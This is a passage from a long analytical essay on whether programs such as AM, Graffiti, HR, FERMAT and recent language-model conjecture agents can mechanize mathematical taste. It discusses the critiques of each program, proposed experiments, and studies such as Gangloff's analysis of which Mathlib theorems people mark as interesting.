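Lenat's larger contribution came before he ran AM, when he worked out how to go backwards from a discovery to rules that could have produced it. In his thesis, he gives the example of primes, which are the numbers with the fewest divisors (apart from 1), so one can reach them with the rule "look at the things for which a function takes an extreme value". Divisors come from multiplication by the rule "consider the inverse of an interesting function". He suggests analysing many discoveries this way to collect rules, then running the rules forwards. Rules collected this way depend a good deal on hindsight,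 and Lenat acknowledged that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" AM's discoveries. He thought it better to give up a discovery than to add a rule that led only to that one.

AM's other new idea suggests that at least one rule was more general than the discovery it was based on. A function can have a largest value as well as a smallest, and AM also defined the numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat recalls disliking the time AM spent on these numbers, because he "knew" that primes were infinitely more valuable. AM then found a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity.

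In this case AM's rules selected an idea that Lenat would have rejected as a matter of taste, but it was a good choice by the standards of a great mathematician. AM could not develop the idea much further, however, and Lenat admits that its best ideas were fully developed only when a person worked on them.

### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism

All these conclusions depend on Lenat's description of his own program. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as an example of a wider problem. They argued that AI researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always stating their theoretical content clearly, which left others with no stable base for further work. They found AM's performance impressive but its techniques obscure. They asked, among other things, how the program handled the rules that suggested new tasks, which the thesis had not made clear.

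Lenat agreed with his critics' general point but wished they had used someone else's program as the example. He conceded that his account had been sloppy in places, but maintained that he had described AM's control structure correctly and that the complications were in the rules. He had often coded several of the published rules as one block, so the program contained about 150 rules, some very large. He also said that some of the details his critics found obscure, about how AM wrote small Lisp programs and tested them on examples, were central to why it worked.

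This reply settled some questions about what AM did but made its success harder to explain. If part of the program's power came from code that the thesis barely described, the published heuristics could not account for everything AM found.

Lenat never ran the most informative experiment, which would have been to remove heuristics systematically. He thought it would be hard to learn much from the results, since some rules existed only to correct particular problems and others had never come into use. Many were also too entangled in the code for him to monitor separately. Removing all of them would have been pointless, he wrote, because AM would then have had nothing to do. AM's heuristics both proposed tasks and selected among them, whereas the rules against triviality in Wang's program only discarded statements, so one could switch them off and see what got through. Lenat suggested rewriting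 AM so that a mechanical procedure generated every permitted step and the heuristics only restricted it.

### Four explanations

In the thesis, Lenat attributed AM's success to its heuristics. He thought AM slowed down because it could not invent new heuristics for its new concepts. By the time it was working on numbers, it had to rely on rules about objects in general.

Lenat then tried to build a program that would discover heuristics too, and the difficulty changed his view of why AM had succeeded. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's success mainly to how it represented concepts. Mathematical concepts are short when written in Lisp, so a small change to one definition often produces another meaningful one, as when "equal" becomes "same length". Heuristics written in Lisp lacked this property, so for Eurisko, AM's successor, Lenat had to design a language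 in which small changes usually made sense.

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that programs perform well mainly because of what they know about their subject, but that in unexpected situations they also need general knowledge and analogies with distant fields. On this view, AM and Eurisko eventually failed because they lacked the vast number of everyday facts that people share, such as that water flows downhill.

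Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, rejected all three explanations. In *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987), a mailing list post, he proposed that AM's operators for making new concepts generated a space dense in interesting ones. If so, a program could apply the operators by brute force, without heuristics or Lisp, and find many of the same concepts with a tolerable amount of extra computation.

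Three operators similar to AM's show why this is plausible.

| Operator | Applied to addition | Applied to multiplication | Applied to powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same number for both inputs | Doubling | Squaring | x to the power x |
| Invert, with one input fixed | Subtraction | Division | Logarithms or roots |
| Repeat | Multiplication | Powers | Repeated powers |

Nearly every entry in the table is a standard operation, and inverting doubling and squaring adds halving and taking square roots. Filling in the table requires no judgment about what is interesting.

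Dietterich's evidence was a program by Wei-Min Shen at Carnegie Mellon University, who devised a set of operators and applied them by brute force. The program produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and iterated exponentiation, without altering the internal definitions of the starting concepts. This is good evidence that a program needs little selection to find the basic operations of arithmetic. But Dietterich's list does not include prime numbers or any conjectures, and AM's reputation rested largely on those.

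Brute force also requires much more computation when a program uses its new concepts to make more. Haase points out that a single round of combinations is small enough to list in full, but that the number grows exponentially with further rounds. Combining ten concepts two at a time in every order, and each with itself, gives 100 new ones. Combining all 110 gives 12,100, and a third round gives about 149 million. Many of AM's operators act on only one concept, so its search space grows more slowly. Even so, AM took about six steps to get from equality to primes.

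Lenat's experiments separate some of these explanations, but not cleanly. When he removed the concept of equality, AM still had all its heuristics but found nothing of interest, so the heuristics alone cannot explain its success. The same result shows that good concepts were dense only in parts of the space AM searched. One such part was around numbers, which AM reached by a single narrow route.

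AM nearly collapsed when it chose tasks at random from the whole agenda, which counts against Dietterich's claim that heuristics were unimportant, at least for a computer of the 1970s. Testing that claim properly requires knowing the proportion of good concepts among those AM created without selection. That proportion was about one in eight in normal runs, but for the random run Lenat says only that most of the new concepts were losers.

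Shen's results weaken the case that Lisp mattered for arithmetic operations, but not for the step to numbers, because AM made that step by editing the definition of equality. *Purposive Discovery of Operators* (Sims and Bresina, 1992) also suggests that the representation mattered, arguing that both AM and Shen's program depended on a special way of representing operators that typically does not suit mathematical operators.

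None of the experiments varied the amount of everyday knowledge. Dietterich observes that AM succeeded without it, so it can't explain the success, but its absence could still explain why the discoveries stopped. Haase argues instead that they stopped because AM's rules produced concepts that the same rules could not use.

Sims and Bresina worked on a problem where good concepts were sparse, that of defining multiplication for the Conway numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. John Conway needed several weeks of hard thought to find the right definition. Sims and Bresina told their program the purpose of the operation, which was to obey the usual laws of arithmetic and agree with ordinary multiplication on ordinary numbers. These requirements helped to reduce a search too large for any computer to 3,468 candidates, and the program found Conway's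 definition. How a program might arrive at such a purpose by itself was outside the scope of their paper.

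## Whether taste supplied by people can count as mechanized

Sims and Bresina gave their program its purpose, Lenat gave AM its heuristics, and Fajtlowicz gave Graffiti its invariants. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether such programs mechanize taste. Setting out each side's argument shows which steps depend on evidence and which on the definition of taste.

The argument for mechanization has three premises:

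1. Graffiti's conjectures engaged leading mathematicians.
2. A rule picked those conjectures out of a vast stream of statements, most of which would have engaged nobody.
3. Picking out what deserves experts' attention is an exercise of taste.

It follows that a rule exercised taste. The argument against also has three:

1. The worth of the program's output traces to choices that people made.
2. A standard that people supply to a program is not the program's own.
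3. Nothing has taste unless it judges by a standard of its own.

It follows that the program has no taste. The two conclusions conflict, so at least one of the six premises is false.

### What the rules chose

Leading mathematicians worked on Graffiti's conjectures. Besides Erdős and Lovász, Larson names Noga Alon, Béla Bollobás, Paul Seymour and Joel Spencer. But this list leaves out the conjectures that nobody took up, and Fajtlowicz had already chosen which ones to send out.

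The claim that a rule picked the conjectures from a vast stream is less secure. With 19 invariants, there are only 342 ways to state that one is at most another. In DeLaVina's rerun, 52 of these held for every stored graph, and a graph theorist could have read all 52 in a few minutes.

The list of inequalities became long only when she added sums of invariants. The filters then kept 115 of 4,214 inequalities (about 3 per cent), and she and Fajtlowicz narrowed those to five (about 4 per cent). If discarding nearly everything is a sign of taste, the human selection involved about as much taste as the automated filtering.

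It also matters why a filter discards statements. The irin filter deleted statements because they followed from others. This is like an assistant removing duplicate applications before a grant committee meets. The committee may choose better because it has less to read, but the assistant has not exercised the committee's judgment. The Dalmatian rule is closer to expert judgment, since experts want bounds that improve on the known ones. But it governs only one of the six choice points, and it cannot make up for a dull target.

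Nobody measured how experts would have judged unfiltered statements about the same invariants. DeLaVina and Fajtlowicz judged only the statements that had passed the filters, so the 29 inequalities that irin deleted in the smaller run may include some they would have liked. Fajtlowicz did once recommend an inequality that followed from simpler ones, because he was curious about the graphs for which its two sides are equal.

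A rule that picks out such statements could have taste, if taste is the ability to choose good problems before the results are known. But demonstrating that ability would take repeated success under different conditions, and Graffiti's celebrated conjectures came mostly from one field and one person's choice of invariants.

### What people put in

The argument against mechanization is largely right that a program's results depend on what people supplied, as Larson's explanation of Graffiti's success suggests. But those people did not necessarily supply the results themselves. Turing (1950) thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to overlook this. They assume that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind, and so they see no merit in working the consequences out. Fajtlowicz knew about average distance and the independence number before he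 gave them to Graffiti, but the program produced the inequality between them.

Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, proposed a way to measure how far the makers of a program had put its results in. They start with the "inspiring set", the known results that guided the programmer. One then removes a piece of the program's knowledge, such as a rule, and lists the valuable results that disappear. The measure is

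number of lost results in the inspiring set ÷ number of lost results outside it.

Suppose that without a certain rule, a program loses four results from the inspiring set and eight other valuable ones. The ratio is 0.5, so the rule helped the program find new results more than it helped reproduce old ones. A ratio above 1 suggests that the programmer tuned the rule to get results already in mind. If the program loses only results from the inspiring set, the rule is fine-tuned.

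Colton and colleagues argue that HR does well by this standard. One of its production rules came from the idea of a group element that is its own inverse, but in number theory the same rule produced the square numbers. They thought AM did worse, because Lenat seemed to have included some knowledge solely to get it from collections to numbers. They did not calculate the ratio for either program, and Colton had written HR. The measure also can't show how much a program added until someone decides which results are valuable.

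The premise that a supplied standard is never the program's own has a long history. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could not originate anything, only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied by asking who could be sure that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

Turing's point about originality applies equally to taste. Graph theorists learn from supervisors and the literature that the independence number is worth bounding. If a standard that came from someone else can never become one's own, most mathematicians have no taste either. An argument that programs lack taste but mathematicians have it must therefore identify some further difference between programs and students.

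Unlike a student, who can come to disagree with her supervisor, Graffiti had no way to conclude that Fajtlowicz was wrong about what makes a conjecture good. This difference is important, but it concerns who can change the standard, and where a standard came from does not determine that.

### Origin, application and revision

"Whose taste was it?" is really three questions: where the standard came from, who applies it, and who can revise it.

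| | Where the standard came from | Who applied it | Who revised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program II | Wang | The program | Wang planned to, after reading the output |
| Graffiti | Fajtlowicz | The program, then Fajtlowicz | Fajtlowicz |
| AM | Lenat | The program | The program changed its scores, but only Lenat changed the rules |
| HR | Its developers, with weights from the user | The program, then the developers | Developers and users, between runs |
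| A graph theorist | Teachers, colleagues and the literature | The graph theorist | The graph theorist, often after criticism |

The programs most resemble the graph theorist in the middle column. Each applied a standard to thousands of cases that its author had never considered, and in this limited sense taste supplied by people can be mechanized. In *The Role of Imagination in Social Scientific Discovery*, Stuart similarly concedes that designers can encode significance into a machine by building it for problems they already consider significant, and that in this sense the machine can make discoveries.

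Stuart then turns to harder cases, where nobody can list in advance which methods and evidence are good, so an investigator has to decide by interpreting the situation. A similar difficulty arises in mathematics when a program encounters something its rules don't cover. For example, Larson and Van Cleemput, not their program, noticed that one of its conjectures depended on writing numbers in base ten.

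The programs differ most from people in how they revise their standards. Fajtlowicz devised the Dalmatian rule after seeing what Forever and Whatever produced. Lenat first thought that numbers with unusually many divisors were a waste of AM's time, but later worked out a theory of them. In both cases a program's output led a person to change his standards. AM changed the worth of its concepts as it ran, but always by rules that Lenat had fixed.

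To gain taste, a program would need to find out when its standards had led it to poor choices, as well as be able to revise them. A program that changed its standards at random would not gain taste, and neither would one that copied every change in its user's preferences. People could tell the program which choices were poor without disqualifying it, since mathematicians also learn from referees and colleagues. Turing proposed educating a machine much as one educates a child, with the experimenter's judgment taking the place of natural selection.

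The argument for mechanization is right that a program can apply part of a standard of taste. But in these programs people supplied the standards and made nearly all the revisions, as the argument against mechanization holds. Neither fact settles whether the standards were good for choosing problems.

### Deciding what to pursue

Philosophers of science call a line of inquiry pursuitworthy if it merits effort. In *Scientific Promise*, the philosopher Enno Fischer (2026) traces the idea to Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as true, but they may pursue one they consider less believable than its rivals. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren's theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was worth pursuing when most research still pointed to acid as the cause. A well-established result, by contrast, may leave little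 to do. Fischer's example is David Hilbert's work on the algebraic theory of invariants, which ended a research programme.

Whether a conjecture is true is likewise separate from whether it is worth working on. People proved special cases of TxGraffiti's conjecture about zero forcing for eight years before a counterexample showed it was false. Whether it deserved that effort depends on what they learned and what else they could have done with the time, and the counterexample does not settle either question.

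A filter such as the Dalmatian rule covers only part of the taste involved in choosing problems. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models (2025)* discusses Daniel McKaughan's reading of the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who held that a hypothesis deserves high priority if testing it would be easy, potentially interesting and informative. The Dalmatian rule tests whether a bound is informative, in a narrow sense. It doesn't estimate how long a proof would take, and judging interest is up to whoever chose the target.

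The work needed to settle a conjecture can also change. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, point out that AI changes which projects are worth doing by making some much easier. They worry that researchers' unstated criteria may drift towards whatever AI makes easy. For conjecture generators, easier settling would change how strict a filter should be. Larson and Van Cleemput found 71 conjectures about prime numbers too many for an expert to consider. If a program could settle each one in an hour, the list would take about three days of computing, and discarding most of it unread would make less sense. Somebody would have to change a fixed filter to account for this.

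A problem's worth also depends on who would work on it. Fischer reports a distinction between what merits a whole community's effort and what merits one person's, given that person's training and available facilities. A single ranking of conjectures could at best capture what merits the community's effort.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make these judgments well. Jamie Shaw, whose argument Fischer discusses, holds that in research with no practical deadline all proposals are equally good bets, so choosing among them is "a matter of taste", meaning mere preference. Shaw relies on studies that compared reviewers' scores with later success, such as citations, and found that reviewers could predict success to some extent within five years but not beyond. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too, because a field can lose its researchers if results take too long, but agrees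 that success in basic research is harder to predict. If Shaw is right, nobody has much long-term taste in pure mathematics, so it would be unfair to require it of a program.

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi examines what happens when researchers delegate the choice of research problems to machine-learning systems. Khosrowi distinguishes working towards a given research goal from setting the goal, and finds that developers of goal-setting systems often move from predicting what scientists will study to recommending that they study it. But scientists may study something because money is available or because well-connected people work on it, so a recommendation needs an independent standard of what merits pursuit. Khosrowi finds that developers have not said what that standard would be.

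One answer is to let people set the values and let the system find the best way to achieve them. Khosrowi doubts that this division would be stable, because researchers often work out what they value during an inquiry. The choice of what the system is trained to predict may also build in other values that are hard to detect, and competition gives people a reason to follow recommendations without much thought. HR's gold standard was a simple version of this arrangement, in which a person chose a classification and the program could not assess whether it was worth having.

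Khosrowi also describes, without endorsing, the view that a discovery is significant only because people played the right part in deciding that it is. On this view, no program could set the standard for significance, however capable it was. Part of the argument against mechanization would then be true by definition, but taste would become a matter of authority. The view would also leave open whether a program could predict better than any mathematician what mathematicians will come to value.

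### Five tests

Experiments could help settle whether a program has the ability. Five would be especially useful, each changing a different part of the process.

Larson's doubt about a program with only new invariants suggests an experiment with two sets of 20 invariants, one from the graph theory literature and one that a computer assembles at random from degrees and distances. Someone would run the same program on both sets, with and without its filter, and ask graph theorists which statements they would spend a week trying to prove. Their answers would show how much the filter improves each list. A dull list from the random invariants would by itself be little evidence about the filter, since even a good filter produces a dull list when all the candidates are dull. But if the filter helps only with the familiar invariants, its success depends on work that people had already done.

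The graph theorists might favour some invariants because they are familiar. Hiding the invariants' names to prevent this would make the statements meaningless.

The fairest baseline for a program's list is a random sample of the statements that hold for every stored example, because both lists have then passed the same test of truth. DeLaVina's figures allow a rough estimate. If the six inequalities she picked were the only interesting ones among the 52 in her smaller run, a random 23 would contain two or three of them on average, while the 23 that irin kept contained all six. In the larger run, if Fajtlowicz's five were the only good ones among the 4,214, a random 115 would probably contain none. Both estimates show the filters at their best, because they assume that no discarded statement was interesting, and nobody judged those statements. HR's experiment included random search, but no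 mathematician compared the results.

A program should also beat a simple rule, such as listing the shortest statements first. If it doesn't, its success may come only from favoring short statements.

One test would remove the filter and let experts choose for themselves. One group of graph theorists could receive all 4,214 inequalities and another only the 115, and each would pick the ten they would most like to work on. At 30 seconds a statement, the long list takes about 35 hours to read and the short one less than an hour. If a third group judged the two sets of ten equally good, the filter would have saved many hours of reading without improving the choice. If the set from the long list was better, the filter would have discarded good conjectures. The result would be clearest for a program like Graffiti. AM's heuristics also proposed its tasks, so experiments that removed them were hard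 to interpret.

If a mathematician defined a new kind of object next year, the field would have no literature. Graffiti's work on polygons and AM's on triangles did not test this case, because people had studied both shapes for centuries. The new field would have no popular invariants for people to supply and no open questions for a conjecture to bear on, so at first nobody could meet Larson's standard within the field. Laudan suggested pursuing whatever is solving problems fastest, but as Fischer notes, a new idea has no record to measure.

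People would probably begin by borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields, so the program should have access to those ideas too. One group of mathematicians could then work with the program's suggestions and another without seeing them. If the second group later arrived at many of the same concepts and questions, this would be good evidence that the program had chosen well. The overlap would also be harder to attribute to what people had supplied, though the borrowed ideas would still need checking.

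One test of a program's taste would be to have it rank its conjectures before anyone works on them, then compare the ranking with mathematicians' opinions years later. The ranking has to come first, because picking out D ≤ α now as the best of the 18 conjectures Fajtlowicz announced in 1986 would rely on hindsight. TxGraffiti already ranks its conjectures by touch number, which measures how often a bound is exact, so researchers could check whether that ranking predicts anything else. Researchers have already trained models to predict citations and experts' ratings, which covers part of this test.

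Publishing the ranking would spoil the test because, as Khosrowi points out, a system's predictions may prove accurate only because scientists acted on them. *Written on the Wall* presents the same difficulty, because mathematicians could work only on the conjectures they had seen. To avoid this, someone could seal a program's ranking of 200 conjectures and circulate a random 100 of them without the scores. Experts would rank the same 200 in secret. Ten years later, comparing both rankings with what had come of the 100 would show whether the program had predicted which were worth the effort, and whether it had done so better than the experts.

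## Measures of interest learned from data and language models

Wang, Fajtlowicz, Lenat and HR's developers all wrote rules for what their programs should look for, and HR's users set the weights by hand. Researchers can now have a computer search for such a rule, ask a language model to judge what is interesting, or fit a formula to choices that mathematicians have already made. People still have to supply the goal of the search, the text that trains the model or the record of past choices, so these methods may only move human judgment to a different step.

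### A measure found by search

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built an environment called FERMAT, modelled on HR, and had a computer write its measures of interest. FERMAT develops a theory from a few starting definitions, using nine rules that make new definitions and four that make conjectures. One rule derives divisibility from multiplication by defining x to divide y if some z exists with y = x × z. A theorem prover then tries to settle the conjectures.

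In FERMAT, a measure of interest is a short Python program that scores each concept or statement given the theory so far. A fixed procedure uses the scores to choose the next step. Tsoukalas and colleagues searched for good measures with an evolutionary method called EvoAbstract. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives some of the best programs so far and writes new ones based on them. The system tries each new program in FERMAT and records its score. Every eight rounds, the language model also extracts useful pieces of the best programs into a library that later programs can use. The researchers also ran the search without this library, which is essentially an earlier method called FunSearch.

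A program scores a point each time it guides FERMAT to an item on a list the researchers drew up. Anything not on the list scores nothing. The list for number theory held 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and the list for a finite field with 27 elements held 67 items. The table gives the average number of items found in a 60-second run.

| Measure | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
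|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's preference for concepts built in few steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five HR measures with equal weights | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote without feedback, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best of those 64 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

When starting from basic arithmetic, the measures found by search led to nearly three times as many items as HR's best measure. Without feedback, the programs GPT-4o wrote to measure how interesting a concept is were on average only slightly better than random choice. The improvement came from trying programs and keeping those that scored well.

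This comparison favours the learned measures, because the researchers used the same list to guide the search and to compare the results, and nobody had tuned HR's measures to that list. The researchers also left out HR's scores for surprise and difficulty, and their printed formula for novelty gives a higher score when more concepts share the same examples, whereas HR's gives a lower one. Searching with half the list and scoring on the other half would show whether the learned measures also work on textbook concepts that were not used in the search.

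Some of the best programs compared the number of examples of a concept with the number of non-examples, much as one of HR's measures does. Others rewarded a concept for using a variety of rules in its construction, which HR's measures do not. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that equality, one of the highly rated concepts, was useful at the start but later filled the theory with redundant statements. When a run did reach prime numbers, the theory was already so large that the useful next steps were hard to find.

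People had to list 180 interesting things, although they did not have to define what makes a concept interesting. HR's gold standard worked similarly but used one classification instead of a list. Under the list-based objective, a concept such as HR's refactorable numbers would have no value unless the textbook included it. People also chose the starting definitions, the production rules, the features the programs could use and the procedure that turned scores into actions.

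AM could change its scores but not its rules, so revising the rules was left to people. EvoAbstract's search now does this job by rewriting a rule that performs badly. But it judges performance by the list, so it cannot detect whether the list is a poor guide to what is worth studying.

### How well language models' ratings match people's

A language model can rate a problem without a definition of interest or a list of targets, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about mathematics. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ratings match people's. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics and used 18 problems, most taken or adapted from American school contests. Each person rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

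The researchers compared average ratings using R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a linear fit to the other explains. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 between models and people, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people's ratings did.

The models did less well at reproducing the spread of opinion. Matching one half of the human ratings to the other meant shifting them by 9.5 points on average. Matching a model's ratings to the human ones took an average shift of 12.4 points for the closest model and between 15.6 and 21.9 for the others. Pooling four models reduced the shift to 9.1. When the researchers asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various reasons for finding a problem interesting mattered to them, the answers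 covered the whole scale. Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers for each reason.

The models' ratings of interest also tracked their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. The R² between a human participant's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47, compared with 0.9 or more for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A generator that used such a model as its filter would in effect select whatever looked hard, although many hard problems interest nobody.

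A conjecture generator needs a judge that works on machine-written statements, but models agreed with people much less about machine-written problems than about human-written ones. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 contest problems, discarded the invalid ones, and asked 30 new participants to rate the rest. The best model's correlation with these ratings was 0.34 (an R² of about 0.11). Models that had matched people on the human-written problems did no better than the others. The result is tentative because the sample was small and neither contestants nor crowdworkers are research mathematicians. Still, it suggests that a judge that works on human-written problems may not work on a generator's output.

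### Who judged the conjecture agents

Several recent systems use language models both to propose research problems and to judge them. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, describe one of the simplest. One model writes a problem, another criticizes it, and the first revises it until the second accepts it. From 200 topics in differential geometry chosen by the researchers, the system produced 665 problems.

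This system still uses a hand-written rule, but the rule is now written in English. The instructions to both models define a good problem as one that shows deep insight, connects different fields and is extremely simple to state, with the Riemann hypothesis, the Atiyah–Singer index theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as examples. The first model must also explain why its problem is good, and the second checks whether the explanation is convincing. This check may reward a persuasive case for a dull problem. Chen and Jiang report that human reviewers found many of the problems to be valuable and unknown to experts, but they do not say who the reviewers were or how they checked the problems. They also concede that the problems are "not so exciting".

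*Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a later agent that develops conjectures from classical problems. The paper's example starts from the Jacobian conjecture, under which a polynomial map between complex spaces of the same dimension must be one-to-one overall if it is one-to-one near every point. This fails for many other maps. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) is one-to-one near every point, but it takes the same value again whenever y increases by 2π.

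Moonshine moved the question to small neural networks. Such a network computes F(x) = Aσ(Bx + c), where x is a list of n numbers, σ is an S-shaped function applied to each of N intermediate values, and A, B and c are fixed. The Jacobian determinant of F measures how F changes volumes near each point, and F is one-to-one near any point where the determinant is not zero. Moonshine conjectures that F is one-to-one overall if the determinant is positive everywhere.

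The agent proved this for N = n and N = n + 1. When N = n, the proof is easy because F is a chain of three one-to-one maps. When N = n + 1, two inputs could give the same output only if their intermediate values lay on a line in one particular direction, and the positive determinant rules this out. When N is larger, the corresponding set has at least two dimensions and the argument fails, so the conjecture remained open for those N.

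The agent had found a precise statement that is neither obvious nor hopeless, and its appeal is easy to see. But it was Chen and Jiang who judged it significant, mainly because it resembles the classical conjecture. They report no outside opinion and do not say how many other conjectures Moonshine produced, so the example shows little about how reliably the agent chooses good ones.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, divided the judgment among several language-model agents. One agent develops a conjecture and arguments that prove part of it. A critic compares each proposed research direction with the closest known result and rejects those that follow routinely from it or only change a parameter. Another agent sees the finished statement without the supporting arguments and assesses what a proof, a refutation and partial progress would each be worth. People supplied the papers and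 open problems the system started from and wrote the instructions that define value.

Long and colleagues tested whether MECA could reconstruct the main results of 20 papers from after 2023, given seven earlier papers for each. It averaged 69 out of 100 for closeness to the published result, compared with 48 for a system that only drafted and revised. This is some evidence of taste, since researchers had thought those results worth proving. But Long and colleagues had already made much of the choice of problem by selecting earlier papers to suit each target. The 20 papers may also have been in the language models' training data.

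In a second test, they gave an automated prover five hours for each of 100 MECA conjectures. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. The researchers attributed 44 of the unresolved cases to technical difficulty and the other ten to faults in the conjecture, such as a missing assumption. These figures show that most of the conjectures were clear enough to work on and that many were hard, but not that they were interesting.

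Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, asked an expert to choose between conjectures without knowing which system had produced them. One agent starts from a paper, follows its citations, and draws a graph of how each theorem changes an earlier one, for instance by weakening an assumption. It then proposes the next change. A second agent had the same language model and budget but could use any method. Both agents were given a theorem about relabelling finitely many positions in the game Wythoff Nim. The first proposed extending the theorem to a family of similar games, while the second proposed a conjecture about relabelling a rectangle of positions.

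Three language models compared the two agents' conjectures for each of 30 papers, making 90 comparisons in all. They preferred the conjecture from the graph in 50 and the other in 29, and had no consistent preference in 11. They tended to rate the graph's conjectures as more significant and ambitious but less plausible. A collaborating mathematician who had written 12 of the papers preferred the graph's conjecture for eight of them and agreed with the majority of the models on nine.

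Chance alone would produce about six agreements out of 12, and would produce eight or more in about one trial in five. The result is therefore weak evidence, but the design is close to what is needed, because the conjectures were open, the judge knew the field, and the question was which conjecture would contribute more to it. The design does not measure whether either conjecture in a pair was worth working on.

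### A measure fitted to mathematicians' choices

A third approach is to infer what mathematicians value from what they have singled out. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this with Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean. It contains about 237,000 theorems written by people, each with a complete proof. Gangloff used three signs that somebody considered a theorem important:

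- Marked: the notes at the head of a file list the theorem among its main results. There are 3,205 of these.
- Listed: the theorem appears on one of four curated lists, which include Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate syllabus.
- Named: a comment calls the theorem by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684 of these.

Gangloff then computed features of each theorem that are available as soon as it is proved. They include the length of the statement, the number of assumptions, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the number of fields the proof draws on. Others measure how much the statement differs from earlier ones and how improbable its wording is according to a language model. Gangloff used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the feature weights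 that best separated the selected theorems from the rest, and tested them on files not used in the fitting.

The results use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen selected theorem outranks a randomly chosen unselected one. Suppose two selected theorems score 9 and 4, and three unselected ones score 7, 3 and 2. The 9 is higher than all three unselected scores and the 4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 5 out of 6 pairs, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff compared theorems only within the same field.

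| What the ranking uses | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use of the theorem in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Features of the statement only | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| All features available at proof time | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
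| All features at proof time and that rating | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the combination, which counts against systems that rely on one. Adding a theorem's later use to the other features barely improved the measure, so measuring the interest of theorems did not require knowing which ones would prove useful.

With figures like these, someone who wanted to find most of the marked theorems would still have to read a great many unmarked ones. For example, an AUROC of 0.783 means that in a field with 10,000 unmarked theorems, about 2,200 of them outrank a marked theorem on average.

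The language model in the table is Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024. When given both the statement and the proof, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes its advantage on listed theorems to its knowledge of which results people teach and survey, which no feature of the theorem contains. Stronger language models now exist, and their results on marked and named theorems may not be so close to those of the features. Gangloff improved the language model's ranking by combining it with the features, which suggests that each contains information that the other lacks.

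Gangloff also asked how far the three kinds of selection reflect a common standard. One set of weights, fitted to all three together, gave an AUROC of 0.758 for marked theorems, compared with 0.783 once Gangloff let the weights vary by kind of selection. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, it therefore kept

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91 per cent

of the signal. The figures for named and listed theorems were 98 and 99 per cent. These weights favour theorems with long proofs behind short statements, deep chains of earlier results and proofs that draw on several fields. They count against statements that a general language model finds unexpected, which sits awkwardly with Conway's advice that a conjecture should be outrageous.

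The percentages measure agreement only on what the features can detect. If two groups disagree about elegance and no feature measures it, their disagreement does not lower the percentages. Separate weights for each field did no better than common ones, but individual authors did differ. Gangloff looked at which results authors stated in their papers' introductions, and estimated each author's departure from the common weights twice, using a different half of the author's papers each time. The two estimates had a correlation of between 0.15 and 0.27, while estimates for different authors were almost uncorrelated. Authors therefore have stable individual tastes, though these had a small effect on the predictions.

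The common weights transferred in part to two older libraries, set.mm (written in the Metamath language) and HOL Light. On Wiedijk's 100 theorems, they did almost as well as locally fitted weights in set.mm (0.769 against 0.778) but worse in HOL Light (0.686 against 0.739). On results named after a person, they beat the locally fitted weights in both libraries. On results with other names, they scored 0.536 in HOL Light and a worse-than-chance 0.416 in set.mm, where most such results are elementary laws such as the commutative law.

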